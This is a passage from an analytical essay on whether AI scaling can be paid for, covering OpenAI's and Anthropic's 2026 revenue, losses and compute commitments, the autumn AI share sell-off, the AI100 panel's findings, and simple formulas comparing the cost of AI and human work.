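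The two methods can produce very different revenue figures for the same business. Suppose a customer buys $100 of access to a model from a cloud company, which keeps $20. A developer that counts the full sale records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. One that counts only its own share records $80 of revenue. Either way, it has $80 to spend. Anthropic's third-quarter sales come to $68 billion at an annual rate, which is much higher than one OpenAI figure and about the same as the other.

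Reclassifying sales can change reported revenue more easily than losses. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of sales, so without outside money it would have had to cut spending by about half. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, put annualized revenue at about $50 billion again at the end of November, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

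Anthropic is much closer to paying for itself. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, it made a profit of 15% of sales, down from 19%. The company blames the drop mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

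Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year was far larger, at $104 billion, but it is a poor measure of whether AI is profitable. The loss came largely from convertible debt, which investors can exchange for shares. That debt became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss.

Anthropic's commitments are a better guide to the risk. The company has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and owes $447.5 billion of that before the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It must pay $69.8 billion by September 2027, slightly more than a year of sales at the third-quarter rate. After that, payments average about $116 billion a year through 2030. If those payments took half its revenue, Anthropic would need sales of $232 billion a year, 3.4 times the third-quarter rate. Another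 $150 to $175 billion in estimated computing payments lies outside the stated total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Multiplying sales by 3.4 is not an absurd target for a company whose sales grew twelvefold in a year. Doubling every year would achieve it in less than two years. But quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its sales by $600 million between the two quarters. Companies always include warnings about growth in a prospectus, so Anthropic's statement that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all" isn't much evidence of trouble. Anthropic also had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at the near-term rate.

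### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell on October 8 after the news about OpenAI's revenue (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026). On October 29, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.6%, their worst day since the company went public. Alphabet had just reported that its cloud sales had doubled, but also that its cash flow was negative and its advertising revenue was below expectations. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5 and ended about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

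Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, which can fall even as models improve. If competition forces prices down, for example, most of the benefit of a better model goes to customers. A fall in share prices can still slow scaling by making it more expensive to raise money. In early November Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 to $2 trillion for its sale of shares to the public. Raising $50 billion would mean giving up 2.5% of the company at the top of that range and 3.3% at the bottom, so the lower valuation would add only a small cost. A developer in that position would have to stop growing only if valuations fell much further or investors refused to buy at all.

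### The AI100 panel

The best-known recent statement of the economic worry comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the twelve-member 2026 panel. According to Constantin, the panel believes that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel also found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or company returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way".

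Other evidence mostly supports the panel on the wider economy. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found that AI had so far done little for overall American productivity, and that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Stanford HAI found measurable gains in narrow tasks but called the evidence for the whole economy early and mixed.

National statistics can miss much of what users get from AI, though. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI produces $172 billion a year in consumer surplus in the United States, which is the value users get beyond what they pay. This suggests that developers could charge some users more, but a company that tried would risk losing them to a cheaper competitor.

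The panel did not forecast a stall. Constantin reports that it expects further gains from better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning. Its closing takeaway, listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that if the present pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five. Its complaint about cost therefore applies to only one way of making progress. OpenAI's accounts fit that complaint better than Anthropic's do.

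### Whether AI work costs less than human work

In the long run, developers can pay for scaling only if customers find AI cheaper or better than the alternative, which for many tasks is a person. The price of an answer is only part of that comparison, because somebody usually has to check the result, and some attempts fail. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v* and it succeeds with probability *p*, then

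$$\text{cost per usable result}=\frac{a+v}{p}$$

Suppose a specialist charges $500 for a task. If an AI attempt costs $50, checking it costs $100 and half the attempts succeed, a usable result costs $300. If longer reasoning raises the price of an attempt to $200 without raising the success rate, a usable result costs $600, more than the specialist charges. If the $200 attempt succeeds 90% of the time, the cost falls to $333. In 1966, ALPAC found the same problem with machine translation, which cost more than human translation once people were paid to fix the output.

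Ord argues that the cost of using AI agents is rising steeply as they take on longer tasks, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. This concern is serious for the hardest tasks, where developers get their best results by letting a model write at great length. Meta, for instance, told investors that its Muse model takes a great deal of compute to run.

However, the cost of matching an earlier result tends to fall fast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could match the best programming score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two months earlier, with less than a quarter of the tokens. Each token cost up to 1.7 times as much, so the total cost fell by more than half. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, though this is the company's claim about its own product.

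The speed of that fall determines how long a high price would delay the use of a new ability:

$$\text{delay in years}=\frac{\ln(\text{AI cost}/\text{human cost})}{\ln(\text{yearly fall in AI cost})}$$

If AI can do a job for five times what a person would charge, and its cost falls tenfold a year, it will match the person's price in about eight months. If the cost falls threefold a year, that will take about a year and a half. If methods stopped improving and only chips got cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would take nearly five years. High costs at the frontier are therefore a modest problem unless methods stop improving, in which case they become a large one.

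Comparing old and new models by price alone also leaves out tasks that the old model couldn't do. On METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks that take people around ten minutes, however much text it generated, while GPT-5 reached tasks that take more than two hours. No amount of spending on GPT-4o would have made it as useful as GPT-5 on the longer tasks.

### When investors lose money and AI keeps improving

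Investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that works. Suppose a company borrows to build a $10 billion data centre, cannot repay the loan and has to sell the building and its chips for $4 billion. The lenders and shareholders lose $6 billion, but the chips run as fast as before. The new owner has only $4 billion to recover, so it can charge less to rent out the chips. A crash could therefore make compute cheaper for a while for any developer that still had money.

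The benefit would not last, because someone still has to pay for the next generation of chips. A long funding shortage would leave developers with ageing equipment and less money for experiments. Today's models depend on budgets that more than double every year, at least for the part of their progress that comes from more compute. Speech recognition and some other lines of work kept improving after the market for AI workstations collapsed in 1987, but they did not depend on such budget growth.

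A crash in share prices would show that investors had paid too much, but would not by itself be evidence about capability. A developer's spending on compute would be a better early sign of a slowdown than its share price, and results from its next models would be better still. In autumn 2026, spending was still rising while the shares fell.

### The economic claim on the four tests

The AI100 panel's argument scores 1 for named mechanism because data and computing costs are measurable, but the panel names substitutes for them. It scores 2 for scope because it concerns scaling as a method, 0 for timing because the panel sets no date, and 1 for deployment economics because the panel says that AI doesn't pay but doesn't compare what a system costs with what it earns.

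A more specific claim is that sales will not cover the planned spending, so investment will level off and progress will slow. This claim also scores 1 for mechanism, because cash flow is easy to measure but better methods could make up for flat spending. It scores only 1 for scope, because a lack of money affects every method that needs compute. It scores 1 for timing, because S&P's forecast and Anthropic's payment schedule suggest an approximate period, from 2027 to 2029. It scores 2 for economics, because it compares developers' costs directly with their sales.

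| Claim | Mechanism | Scope | Timing | Economics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is short of data and costs too much (AI100, 2026) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Sales will not cover planned spending, so investment will level off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

### The other wall claims restated as claims about cost

The claim about pretraining improves the most when it is restated in terms of money. It was wrong to say that larger runs no longer help, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, but the claim that larger runs cost more than customers will pay describes what happened to GPT-4.5 very well. The main weakness of the restated claim is that a result that is too expensive at first may not remain so, since OpenAI reached about the same loss in 2026 with GPT-5.5.

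Ord's argument that cheap RL scaling is ending remains strong when the question is whether revenue can pay for more scaling. It was already about cost, and another tenfold increase is expensive once RL takes as much compute as pretraining. The claim that RL only brings out existing ability is weaker on this question, because customers have no reason to care whether the base model already had the ability. If a base model needs 14 attempts to do what it can do in one after RL, then RL has made the result about 14 times cheaper to produce, and it also saves the work of finding the right attempt.

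The claim that data costs will limit scaling is more persuasive for expert knowledge than for web text. Licensing 129 trillion tokens of web text at roughly what Google pays Reddit would cost about $13 billion a year, while the training run that used them would cost about $5 billion. But developers would not have to pay that much. With four passes over the same text, they would need only about 36 trillion distinct tokens, and having a model rewrite some of the text adds about a fifth to the compute. The price of these substitutes limits how much a shortage of web text can add to costs. For expert knowledge, a developer may have to pay specialists to write and check each task.

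A shortage of power at particular sites is a weaker objection to scaling on cost grounds, because generating equipment is cheap compared with the chips it powers. But more spending can only partly remove the delays caused by permits and queues.

Succi and colleagues' argument about small exponents, however, is stronger for cost than for energy use. With an exponent of 0.10 and today's chips and methods, a training run that halves the reducible loss would need only about an eighth of the electricity that all data centres used in 2025, but it would cost around $100 billion, twice OpenAI's annualized revenue.
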